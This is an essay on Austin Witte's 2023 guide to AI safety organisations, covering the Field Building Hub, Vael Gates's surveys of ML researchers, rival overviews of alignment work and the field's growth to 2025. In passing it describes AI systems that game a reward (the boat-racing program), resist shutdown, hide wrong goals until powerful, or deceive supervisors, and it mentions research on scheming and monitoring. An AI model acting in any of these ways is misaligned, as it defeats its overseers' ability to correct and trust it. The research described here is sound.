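# Austin Witte's overview of AI safety organizations, researchers and resources for machine-learning researchers

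## What the guide is and why it was commissioned

*A Brief Overview of AI Safety/Alignment Orgs, Fields, Researchers, and Resources for ML Researchers* is Austin Witte's guide to the people, organisations and papers in AI safety, written for machine learning (ML) researchers at universities and companies. Witte posted it on 2 February 2023 to LessWrong and the EA Forum, two linked discussion sites that publish much of the writing on AI safety. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The post takes about two minutes to read and is mostly introduction. It links to the guide itself, which comes as a short and a long Google document and covers the field up to the end of 2022. Witte says the documents list organisations and researchers, summarise some of their work, and include keyword tags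 so that readers can scan for familiar subjects.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Witte's circle is chiefly concerned with harm from future systems far more capable than those of 2022. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Vael Gates, whose organisation commissioned the guide, gave an example in *Risks from Advanced AI* (2022), a talk to computer scientists at Stanford. Designers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game, but they trained it to collect points. It scored well without racing by circling in a corner of the course and picking up bonuses. This did little harm in a game, but Gates worried about much more general systems, because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep people from switching it off, and a mistake in the goal might then be impossible to correct. Gates argued that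 this could lead to human extinction, which is what they mean by "existential risk".

Witte's guide does not add to that research. It belongs to field-building, the work of bringing people, money and institutions into a research field.

### The AI Safety Field Building Hub

On 28 July 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, published *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. Effective altruists who wanted to do AI safety research could already apply to a range of training programmes. Those who wanted to do field-building had much less guidance, and Gates wondered whether these people had to invent their own projects. The Hub would hire them as contractors, at roughly $30 to $40 an hour, and give them a project and some mentoring.

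Gates's own projects aimed at working AI researchers, whom they thought other field-builders neglected in favour of students. Gates ultimately wanted to get more very talented people into alignment research, and saw the shortage at PhD level and above. They thought people at that stage were less willing than undergraduates to change careers unless a lot of support was already in place. Gates therefore wanted to improve the wider AI research community's opinion of safety work as well as win over individuals, so that people who took it up could still gain prestige and advance. Gates also thought clumsy outreach could do more damage among researchers than among students, and so planned to be choosy about hiring.

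The money came mainly from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November when FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. Gates recorded the effects in dated notes at the top of the announcement. Gates was still encouraging people to apply on 31 October, had stopped hiring by 12 November, and wrote on 1 February 2023 that the Hub had ended.

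Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) came out a day later, by universal time. Witte's guide went up on the EA Forum about four hours after it, so the guide was among the last things to come out of the Hub. Gates lists it there with the write-ups that the Hub commissioned for an outreach survey of AI researchers, alongside a summary of forecasts about advanced AI and a set of counterarguments to AI safety with links to refutations. The survey used only some of these, and Gates does not say which. Gates also names Witte among the people who helped with data collection, copyediting and operations.

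Gates wrote in the retrospective that they had basically failed at two stated aims, taking on projects that the community suggested and mentoring newcomers. They had not done an impact assessment, and instead offered some numbers from a series of interviews and from the pilot of the outreach survey. They planned to carry on with a narrower organisation, probably under the name Arkose.

### What the interviews and the pilot survey found

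Before the Hub existed, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom between early February and early March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them came from the author lists of the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, because Gates did not want to attract only people who already cared about them. Gates asked the researchers when, if ever, AI would have the general abilities needed to do a chief executive's or a scientist's job. Gates then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they would resist shutdown, and debated the researchers' replies.

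Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, while 76% had heard of AI safety. The alignment figure is low for people who publish at the field's top conferences, and it is a large part of the case for outreach to them.

On 29 July 2022, five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 with follow-up questions, and 82 replied. Forty-two of the 82 (51%) said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it led them to take some new action in their work. There was no comparison group, and Gates had also conducted the interviews, so these figures may overstate the effect of a single conversation with a stranger. The sample was also unusual. In a comment on the interview transcripts, Gates put the response rate to the invitations at "usually <5%", from memory, and thought that the sample favoured friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about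 their work, to help, or to earn the fee.

Gates noted in *Predicting Researcher Interest in AI Alignment* (2023) that none of the 12 people who make up the 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. This makes it hard to count what they did afterward as recruitment.

Interviewees' answers when Gates asked whether they would work on alignment were more useful for the guide. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Gates came to think that researchers heard the question as something like "could I fit in an alignment project that relates to my research?" Few researchers will drop a research programme,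 but more might add a project to it. Gates therefore advised bringing them concrete problems close to their existing work and spending less time on general philosophy.

Gates also compared subfields. People in inference and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) seemed more sympathetic to the arguments about risk, while people in optimisation and computer vision seemed less interested in alignment. Gates called these analyses "chaotic" and said not to trust them, which seems right given that only 97 people were divided into so many groups.

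*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Collin Burns, 2022) reports the pilot survey, which dealt with what to give such people to read. The 28 participants were researchers with 2021 papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, another large conference. They went through eight introductory pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The survey took about five hours.

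"More is Different for AI", a blog series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first on all three measures. A talk by Gates about the interviews came next, along with an essay in which Sam Bowman urges his fellow language-processing researchers to engage with safety. Pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell followed, then Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods was second to last, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI was last. Effective altruists tend to like the bottom three, and so did Gates and Burns. In written answers, participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fears. They wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

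The exact order deserves little weight. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter on the EA Forum calculated that a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. Everybody read the pieces in the same order, with the authors' names visible. Gates, who wrote one of the pieces, was also running the survey and had not yet paid the participants, but thought they had been quite willing to criticise. The contrast between the top and bottom of the list is more believable because the written complaints fit it.

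It also fits a later and far larger survey, in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Judging by the title of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most did not name extinction. But asking about their biggest worry cannot show how many worry about extinction to a lesser degree.

After five hours of reading, 2 of the 28 people were highly interested in alignment and another 6 were pretty interested, while 2 seemed actively aggravated, according to the retrospective. "This ratio is not great," Gates wrote, and they wanted better numbers before trying the survey on more people.

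### The gap the guide was meant to fill

For much of 2022, when outreach led a researcher to ask what to do next, Gates answered from an email draft. They kept adding links to it, haphazardly by their own account, as they talked to researchers and needed to send them something promptly. Gates and Burns asked for more short technical primers, more published papers to forward, and more collections of problems that an ML researcher could start on immediately. The request is most specific in the retrospective: which existing papers should a researcher from a given subfield read if they want to do an alignment project?

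Witte has the same person in mind, somebody with expertise in a subfield and momentum in their career who wonders which alignment projects they could take up "relatively easily". The tags by keyword and subfield are meant to help this reader quickly judge whether anything is close to their own work. Witte called the collection "one step" towards meeting the need. Gates presumably agreed that it was only one step, since the retrospective still listed the question as something to be done on the day the guide came out.

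### Which newcomers to seek

Field-builders disagreed about whether this was the right reader to reach. In the comments on a list of resources for AI researchers, Gates explained why they rarely sent people straight to LessWrong, the home of the rationalists, a community with its own vocabulary and long-running arguments about AI. Gates wrote that one of the "active disagreements" was over how far newcomers to alignment should be the sort of people who enjoy that site. Gates wanted a broader audience, including people who would rather work in academia or industry at some distance from the rationalists, and expected anyone with a taste for LessWrong to find it soon enough through Google or with a nudge. Gates denied that this approach was "shying away from reality" and described it as working out how the field could grow, given that people have different motives.

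The opposing case is made best in the comments on the pilot survey. On LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so it may just be easier to agree with. This reader guessed that a typical ML researcher would finish the series and continue their career unaffected, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least know that alignment was a real subfield and why people feared catastrophe. Another reader thought the researchers had trouble with the content of the arguments, not the presentation. On the EA Forum, a commenter worried that gentler introductions might attract people who then worked on topics less relevant to existential safety. If so, the field would grow without becoming much more useful.

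Gates conceded that the readings differed in content as well as style, and thought the crux was how much researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. Nobody in the thread had data on this. If good alignment research is mostly good ML research on well-chosen problems, a list sorted by subfield is close to ideal. But if choosing those problems well requires a particular view of the danger, a reader who picks the nearest familiar paper may end up doing roughly what they would have done anyway.

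Some commenters also defended the gentle approach because a researcher who starts from uncontroversial premises might reach the harder conclusions alone, or be readier to hear them a year later. This alarmed one reader, who feared that the community was starting to choose arguments for being persuasive rather than true. The commenter who had made the suggestion replied that they had never proposed saying anything untrue. One person suspected that researchers call authors "speculative" and "philosophical" when they don't already respect them, and proposed swapping the names on the essays to find out. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted that they would have the time or money to test it.

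A commenter on the EA Forum thread raised an objection that applies to both camps. To the commenter, the exercise seemed to assume that the arguments for AI risk were correct and that only the framing was in question, when knowledgeable researchers who disagreed might have reasons worth drawing out. Gates pointed to their talk on the interviews, which does go through such reasons, but attributed much of the disagreement to the two groups having different goals. That is a rather quick answer to people who had objected to the arguments themselves.

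Distance from academia appeals to people in AI safety partly because papers take time to write. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend that time. A forum post is quicker, but researchers who never visit the forum will probably not see it.

Witte's guide largely follows Gates's approach, since it starts from the reader's existing skills rather than the case for existential risk. But it appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where few of its intended readers were likely to find it on their own. Witte seems to have expected this, and also offered the guide to anyone who "knows someone" thinking of moving into alignment research.

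## How the guide was compiled and what picture of the field it gave

Witte began by looking into organisations already familiar to him or her and summarising their work. Witte also got a list of researchers to investigate from the Hub, then followed up work mentioned in posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and went through the organisations' and researchers' websites and papers. The project took a little over 40 hours.

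That is a sensible method for a week's work, but it favours groups that forum writers already discuss. It could easily miss a university lab whose members publish at conferences and never post on a forum. The Hub's list was probably the main safeguard, because Gates had interviewed authors from the major conferences early in 2022 and kept a resource page naming professors who were publishing and recruiting students.

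Because the documents could not cover every research direction and stay concise, Witte chose papers that either gave a representative sample of the ideas people were actively working on or set out a research agenda, meaning the problems and methods that a person or group pursues. Links were there for readers who wanted more. A representative paper shows an ML researcher what a finished project looks like, while an agenda explains what a group hopes to do next. The chosen papers and agendas are not necessarily a group's best work, and Witte did not present the selection as a ranking.

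According to Witte, the documents cover both academic and independent researchers and include guides for people trying to enter the field. The post gives three examples of organisations: DeepMind's safety team, OpenAI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on alignment. In the retrospective, Gates lists the guide as a "List of AI alignment / safety organizations", so organisations were probably its main part, though Witte's title also mentions fields, researchers and resources.

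The tags let readers use the guide without knowing which organisation does what or having a view on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Someone who studies how image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures, for example, can scan for a keyword from that work, read the summaries beside it and open a paper.

### Who was doing what in 2022

Witte's post compares the guide with one other overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland. That overview came out in August 2022 and took about 75 hours, and Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it. John Wentworth, whose research is among the approaches it covers, was then mentoring Larsen in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

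A table near the top has 24 rows, each with a group or approach, the problem it focuses on, its current method and its size. These are nine of them, in plainer words and without the methods:

| Group | Main problem | People in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Getting language models to behave as intended | About 35 technical staff (a guess) |
| OpenAI | Supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check | 30 on alignment, 100 on making AI more capable |
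| DeepMind | Several, including supervision and AI that learns the wrong goal | 20–25 on two alignment teams |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Getting AI to learn what people want | About 20 (a guess) |
| Redwood Research | AI that ends up with goals its training did not intend | 12–15 research staff |
| MIRI | Several, including AI that deceives its developers | 11 research staff |
| Jacob Steinhardt's lab, Berkeley | AI that meets conditions unlike its training | 9 PhD students and postdocs |
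| David Krueger's lab, Cambridge | AI that learns the wrong goal | 7 students |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Finding out what a model knows but does not report | 3 researchers |

OpenAI's row refers to a plan with several steps. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the model for those they rate highly. This stops working once the model does things too complicated for people to judge, so OpenAI wanted other AI systems to help the raters and further systems to help check those, with people at the bottom of the hierarchy. Its researchers were practising with models that summarised books and criticised their own work. They hoped eventually to build an aligned system good enough to help solve the rest of the alignment problem.

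ARC's researchers also worried about what people can check, but most of their work was theoretical. Suppose that one model, the predictor, forecasts what will happen in the world, and a second model, the reporter, is meant to answer people's questions using the information in the predictor. If the reporter is trained in the obvious way, on answers that people have labelled as true, it may learn to give the answers a person would give instead, because a person is simpler to model than the predictor. The two kinds of answer would agree wherever people judge correctly, but differ on the questions where people most need help. ARC was looking for a training method that reliably produced answers based on the predictor's information.

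MIRI's staff thought that alignment was very hard and that nobody was close to solving it. MIRI mostly supported researchers pursuing their own directions, in the hope that one would turn out well. Some researchers worked on how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself, since no system has enough memory to hold a perfect model of its own workings.

The 24 rows add up to roughly 225 to 250 people who work on safety. The total is crude, because the rows mix students with employees and give no figure for two university labs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a fairly close estimate of about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research in 2022. One person could survey a field of that size in 40 hours, at least in outline.

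The staff numbers also matter because a list makes the groups look more alike than they are. About a third of the rows describe half a dozen people or fewer, and one is mostly a single person's summer project, while DeepMind also gets one row. Witte does not mention staff numbers among the guide's contents, and a newcomer looking for a job or a supervisor would need them.

Larsen and Lifland expected to get things wrong and invited corrections. An employee of the Center for AI Safety prompted a partial rewrite of its entry. After Larsen admitted knowing little about DeepMind's current technical work, researchers there explained what its teams did. Some of the post's accuracy therefore came from publishing it where the people it described would see it.

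### Six hours and seventy hours

Akash Wasil, who had commented on Larsen and Lifland's post before it came out, published a much quicker overview on 20 September 2022, a cheat sheet that took about six hours to make. It sums up each researcher, organisation or training programme in one sentence, nearly always beginning with "Let's". It covers the groups Wasil considered most promising or popular, with a bias towards familiar ones.

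An Anthropic employee complained that Wasil's one-sentence description of the company missed the point of its work and left most of it out. The employee offered a full paragraph that stressed hands-on experience with safe systems "without making things worse". Wasil made small edits and pointed readers to the paragraph but did not adopt it. Wasil wanted to avoid jargon, and also thought it debatable whether Anthropic was in fact avoiding the harm that comes from speeding up AI progress. The writer of a directory entry has to decide whether to accept a group's account of its own aims.

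Wasil used Larsen and Lifland's post as a source, and Larsen helped edit the cheat sheet. Witte in turn drew on forum posts. Agreement among these overviews about which groups matter is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors read and corrected one another's work.

Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) had sorted alignment research by the reasons people gave for doing it. Nanda had spent a year trying to get into alignment work and had found the field confusing. The full series that the overview introduced took about 70 hours, and more than 30 people gave feedback. A longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, explains the five types of approach.

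Some researchers try to prevent a particular catastrophe. In one scenario, a system with the wrong goals behaves well until it has enough power to pursue them openly. In another, people give AI systems targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, and the economy comes to depend on those systems before anyone can correct the targets. Other researchers start from a plan for building safe AI. In one plan, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, even when both systems are far cleverer than the judge.

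People who are unsure how events will go often prefer work that would help in many scenarios, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Others think that researchers don't yet understand concepts such as "intelligence" or "values" well enough to do reliable work, and try to clarify them. Nanda's remaining type is field-building, which aims to have a large and capable community ready when the problems become clearer.

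Nanda wrote for people who already understood why alignment might matter and wanted to know what alignment researchers worked on. Witte's intended reader knows ML research well but may have only just heard of alignment, which explains much of the difference in design. But a keyword doesn't explain why a topic might matter for safety. "Robustness", for example, is a large subfield of ordinary machine learning, concerned with making systems that keep working on data unlike their training data. Nanda explains why it might bear on catastrophe: the people who run a dangerous system probably won't want a disaster, so if one happens, the likely cause is a system that did well in training and then behaved badly in the real world. A specialist in robustness could find the right paper through a tag and never come across that argument.

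Nanda warned that a lot of work fits several of his categories, and that researchers can agree on how to pursue interpretability but have very different motives for it. He finished only part of the series and has since marked the longer draft "extremely out of date".

### Finding work and judging it

Larsen and Lifland give opinions on most of the groups, which helps a researcher who has found three familiar projects through the tags choose one. Some of those opinions distinguish between groups that would share a keyword.

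OpenAI and Conjecture, a company of about 20 people, both hoped to use language models to speed up alignment research. Larsen was excited about Conjecture's version and critical of OpenAI's, and explained why in a footnote. Conjecture wanted a model that had only learned to predict text, without any rewards that might give it goals of its own. OpenAI's method used rewards, which Larsen thought would produce agents that might seek power or deceive the people supervising them. Larsen may have been wrong about this. Both projects would fit under the heading "language models", but an ML researcher choosing between them would want to know the argument.

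Lifland was even more explicit about Ought, a non-profit research lab where Lifland used to work. Ought wanted developers to supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning instead of only rewarding good results. Lifland gave a 10% chance that systems of this sort could compete with the usual kind on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). If they could, Lifland saw a 3% chance that they would also be substantially better aligned, and if both held, a 1% chance that Ought would build AGI or strongly influence whoever did. Together these give a 0.003% chance, which Lifland thought might still justify the money given the stakes. Lifland made the numbers up on the spot, but a reader who disagrees can see which one to change.

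The opinions also depend on forecasts about which Larsen and Lifland disagreed. Larsen expected AGI in about ten years, while Lifland's median was 25 to 30 years. Larsen gave mathematical theories like those at MIRI less than a 10% chance of connecting with modern machine learning in time, but would have been much more optimistic about them if AGI were further off. A newcomer who adopted Larsen's ratings would also be adopting Larsen's timeline, so Witte had some reason to let readers judge for themselves. On the other hand, one commenter on Larsen and Lifland's post valued its outside view because researchers can be deluded about the promise of their own work. Summaries that stay close to a group's papers and stated agenda, as Witte's presumably do, give little protection against that.

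Searching by existing skills also biases most ML researchers towards experimental work on current models, because few of them will recognise tags from decision theory or the mathematics of agency. That is fine if they can contribute most there, which is plausible for people with years of experience in such work. But they will have chosen it because it was familiar, without comparing it with anything else.

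Witte regarded the guide and Larsen's post as complementary. Neither fully contains the other, and Witte thought Larsen's had a slightly stronger and more curated focus on fields and projects, while the guide emphasised general resources and example areas of work for newcomers. This seems about right if the reader can follow both. Larsen objects to OpenAI's plan partly because it is "vulnerable to the godzilla problem", which roughly means relying on one monster to fight another. Regular readers of LessWrong would know the phrase, but a computer-vision researcher who had just found an interesting paper through a tag would probably need it explained.

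### The missing universities

Soon after Larsen and Lifland published their post, David Krueger pointed out in a comment that it left out academic groups, including Krueger's own at Cambridge. Krueger called this "a pretty glaring oversight", though not a surprising one on LessWrong, and named seven other professors. Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Sam Bowman and Roger Grosse had some connection to the forum's community, while Aleksander Madry, Percy Liang and Scott Niekum had less.

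Lifland replied that the omission was not malicious, that they knew little about most of these groups, and that they would gladly add short write-ups if the groups sent them. Larsen apologised and added a disclaimer. Another commenter thought it might be frustrating for people who had already published dozens of papers on their work to have to explain it again. One of the two authors conceded this and agreed that a post about "everyone" had needed a clearer warning from the start.

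The discussion then turned to why academic work was hard to include. Somebody who had spent about two hours on the professors' papers and websites could summarise the research quickly but struggled to work out the motives behind it. Academics may write a paper because the problem is interesting, because a student liked it, because the work might reduce the risk from AI, or for some mixture of these reasons. One reply was that it is up to authors to explain why their work matters for safety. Another was that the community should judge research by its technical content rather than its motives, since some work with no safety motive is more relevant than work that has one.

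The later version of the post has entries for Krueger, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Bowman. So the table includes three of the four professors with ties to the community and none of the three with weaker ties. The new entries are thin in places. Larsen was not sure what Hadfield-Menell was working on, guessed at Krueger's motives, and declined to give an opinion on Bowman's research because he didn't understand it. Wasil's cheat sheet, published a few weeks after the original post, lists no university labs among its research groups.

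Witte explicitly included academics, and the guide's format suits them better than Larsen and Lifland's does. Keyword tags describe a paper's technical content, so Witte could list a professor's work on robustness without first establishing why the professor did it, which the person with two hours to spare had been unable to do. But readers have to work out the connection to safety themselves, which is hard for someone new to the subject.

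How fully Witte met Krueger's objection depends on which academics made the list, and Witte names none in the post. The three organisations given as examples are two companies and a non-profit. Someone who compiles a list by starting from known safety organisations and following forum links will reach Steinhardt early and Madry or Liang late, if at all. Yet Madry and Liang are among the researchers an ML researcher is most likely to know already, so their work would have been a natural starting point.

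## What became of the guide and of the field it listed

Witte's guide drew little attention. It has 18 points from readers' votes on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The only comment on LessWrong is from Charlie Steiner, who found the post well after publication, called it "perfect to point someone to" and upvoted it. The EA Forum version has five comments, four of them about moving files.

Points are a poor measure of this guide, though, because forum regulars cast the votes and were not its main intended readers. Steiner's comment describes a kind of use that neither site records, such as forwarding a Google document to a colleague.

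At least two later comments link to Witte's post. One, from October 2024, is in a thread of short notes by the LessWrong user wassname. The other, from February 2025, is under *Introducing SyDFAIS*, Moneer's proposal of a seven-step method for coordinating AI safety field-building. When a reader asked whether anybody had already analysed the field, Moneer gave the guide as one of three examples but called the existing analyses fragmented, a judgement based on limited desk research and two conversations. Moneer apparently relied on a different resource, the map at AISafety.com, for a count of the field's organisations and projects (247 in December 2024).

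### The search for a maintainer

In the post, Witte asks anyone willing to keep the guide updated to contact Witte or Gates. On the EA Forum, plex offered to take it into AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by the video-maker Rob Miles. The site already kept its articles in Google Docs, so Witte only had to move the two documents into a shared folder. The site's editors would retitle them as questions and keep them current.

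Witte liked the idea but could not move the documents because the folder was read-only, and was equally happy for plex to copy them. The files' owner, apparently someone other than Witte, could not move them either and also agreed to copying. Plex then sent an invitation with editing rights and said that one canonical version would be best. The discussion ends there, and nobody in it confirms that any documents were moved or copied.

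AISafety.info has a page with the same purpose as Witte's guide, *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, which briefly summarises 27 organisations. It doesn't mention Witte, and nothing suggests that it derives from the guide. It groups organisations by type (independent, academic, company or defunct) and has no subject tags. Its entry on MIRI describes the organisation as of June 2024, so even a page with editors can fall out of date.

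Gates, the other contact for updates, founded Arkose and later led content at the research non-profit FAR.AI before leaving, according to FAR.AI's profile page, *Vael Gates*.

### Later directories

Arkose continued the Hub's outreach to working ML researchers and made the closest thing to a successor to Witte's guide. In an FAQ, Arkose described a list of AI safety papers that visitors could filter by topic, with resources chosen for professors, PhD students and people in industry.

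A copy of the list, *AI Safety Papers*, has 21 main entries under six topics, each with a short explanation of why the work matters. The explanation for robustness is that more capable models will be harder to monitor, people will have more reason to break their safeguards, and the models themselves may become deceptive. The page also recommends Steinhardt's series and Bowman's essay, two of the readings that did best in Gates's pilot survey. Sixteen of the 21 entries are dated 2023 or later, so a reader with only Witte's documents would miss most of them.

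Arkose announced in 2025 that it was closing for lack of money. It had spent a year applying to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no feedback from them. Between December 2023 and June 2025 its staff spoke to 311 ML professionals, and 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% (about 162 people) gave feedback, and they did so straight after the call, so the result reflects first impressions. Asked why funders had not been keener, Arkose guessed that they might fear putting senior researchers off, a risk Gates had also raised in 2022. Arkose expected the papers page to stay online with less frequent updates.

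The AISafety.com map has fared better. It began in 2023, and Bryce Robertson announced a redesign in *Map of AI Safety v2* (2025), with 16 categories that include funding, governance, podcasts and empirical research. Plex and others helped with the new map. The site also has a searchable list of the map's contents and a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, so that readers can tell these from projects the editors missed. Anyone can send corrections. According to *Resources for AI Safety*, the site depends heavily on volunteers and had a very small budget. Its maintainers were still updating the map in March 2026, on the 7th and the 25th.

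The map shows which groups exist, but it is less helpful for finding a project close to one's own research, because "empirical research" covers dozens of groups that study very different things. A computer-vision researcher would have to search the one- or two-sentence descriptions for a familiar word.

The *Shallow reviews* are annual surveys of research agendas. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, came out later in 2023, when Witte's guide was less than a year old, and described existing maps of alignment research as "mostly too old to guide you". The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours on each in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a rate at which Witte's 40 hours would have covered 20 entries.

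For the 2025 edition, the compilers went through a year of Twitter, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers) and every alignment paper on the main preprint server. They collected more than 3,000 links and organised about 800 in the published review. They also regrouped the agendas by type of solution and relied less on the charisma of the people behind them. This brought the review closer to Witte's sorting by subject.

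The entry on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, explains that if a model has learned something dangerous about viruses or hacking, erasing that knowledge is much cheaper than training a new model. It lists researchers and funders, gives an estimate that 10 to 50 people work on the problem full-time, and links to 18 pieces of work and to a critique of existing tests of unlearning as inconclusive. The entry gives an ML researcher a familiar subject, its connection to safety and an objection together, which neither Witte's tags nor Larsen and Lifland's opinions could do alone.

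Arb Research admits that its review is too long to read and that the compilers lack specialist knowledge of almost all the work it covers. The review also leaves out policy and misuse. It needed funding, which came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

### How much the field grew

A directory of AI safety now has far more to cover. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in 2022 to 1,100 in September 2025. He estimates that technical research doubled from 300 to 600, while non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500, or from a quarter of the field to almost half.

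McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. For the non-technical groups, McAleese also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

Commenters thought McAleese's count was too low for some organisations and too high for others. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had counted. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs did relevant work. The first commenter also pointed out that the method measures employment at AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who work on safety without using the label. Several Chinese groups were missing too. McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy for the size of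 the field.

The definition of who counts matters even more than these errors. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on the routine work of adjusting models to behave better, which is mostly done by product-facing teams at AI companies. Including all of them could nearly double McAleese's technical total. I would not rely on either figure, but the growth is easier to believe.

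 In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300.

Thirty of the roughly 70 technical organisations on McAleese's list date from 2023 or later, so a guide to the field at the end of 2022 could not have included them. Three of the largest of these organisations test what AI models can do and how they behave. METR, which began as a project within the Alignment Research Center, checks whether models could act autonomously in dangerous ways. Apollo Research tests them for deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50 technical FTEs, more than any other organisation on the list. Together the three have 100 of the 604 technical FTEs that McAleese counted as active.

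Most of the older groups still exist. McAleese marks only three technical groups as closed: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI's technical side, and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. (Bowman now leads a team at Anthropic.) But a list compiled in 2025 will tend to miss groups that closed quietly or changed their purpose. Encultured AI, for example, set out to test safety ideas inside a video game but turned to healthcare in 2024.

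### DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI

The three organisations that Witte's post gives as examples still exist, but 2022 summaries of them would mislead readers to varying degrees.

Witte's overview is probably least misleading about DeepMind. In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Larsen and Lifland had described two alignment teams. By December 2025 the structure was more elaborate, according to an outline by g-leech (2025), one of the *Shallow review*'s compilers. One division, AGI Safety & Alignment, worked on interpretability, on helping people supervise AI, and on automating alignment research. Another, Frontier Safety, assessed dangerous capabilities and worked on preventing misuse and loss of control. A separate group handled the safety of Gemini, the company's main model.

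Much of this continues the earlier work, but particular methods have gained and lost favor. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported poor results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into pieces people can understand, and gave them lower priority. The researchers include Neel Nanda, who wrote the 2021 overview of alignment research.

MIRI changed much more, making policy and communications its top priority in 2024. It had already shifted its main focus from building a community to mathematical research in 2013, and then to more engineering-heavy work in 2017. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

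MIRI (2025) describes a communications team of about seven, a governance team that drafts international agreements, and a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI's main project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The projected budget for 2026 still had $2.3 million for "research", but that includes most of the governance work. MIRI later reported that a fundraiser with a $6 million target brought in about $3.4 million, including matching money.

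In autumn 2026, MIRI published a memo on China's willingness to cooperate over AI and promoted AI StopWatch, its new channel for news and analysis. It also publicized a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, one of the conferences whose authors Gates had interviewed. An ML researcher who went to MIRI because of a 2022 description would find little of the mathematics it described, but might find a different use for their skills.

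According to the AISafety.com map, roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left during 2024. That October, Miles Brundage resigned and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team (*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, and his AGI readiness team was disbanded*, 2024). OpenAI also no longer has its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and Arb Research found no named successor at the end of 2025.

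OpenAI still had safety staff after this. Arb Research lists an alignment team, a preparedness team for severe risks, and several groups within a larger safety division, with another on misalignment still to come. The company also published research on training models not to scheme and on monitoring their reasoning. Much of the safety work it makes public now appears in the long reports that accompany new models.

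Arb Research lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and points instead to the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. In 2022, OpenAI had a plan that Larsen and Lifland could describe step by step and criticise. Anyone updating Witte's guide at the end of 2025 would have had no such plan to link to.
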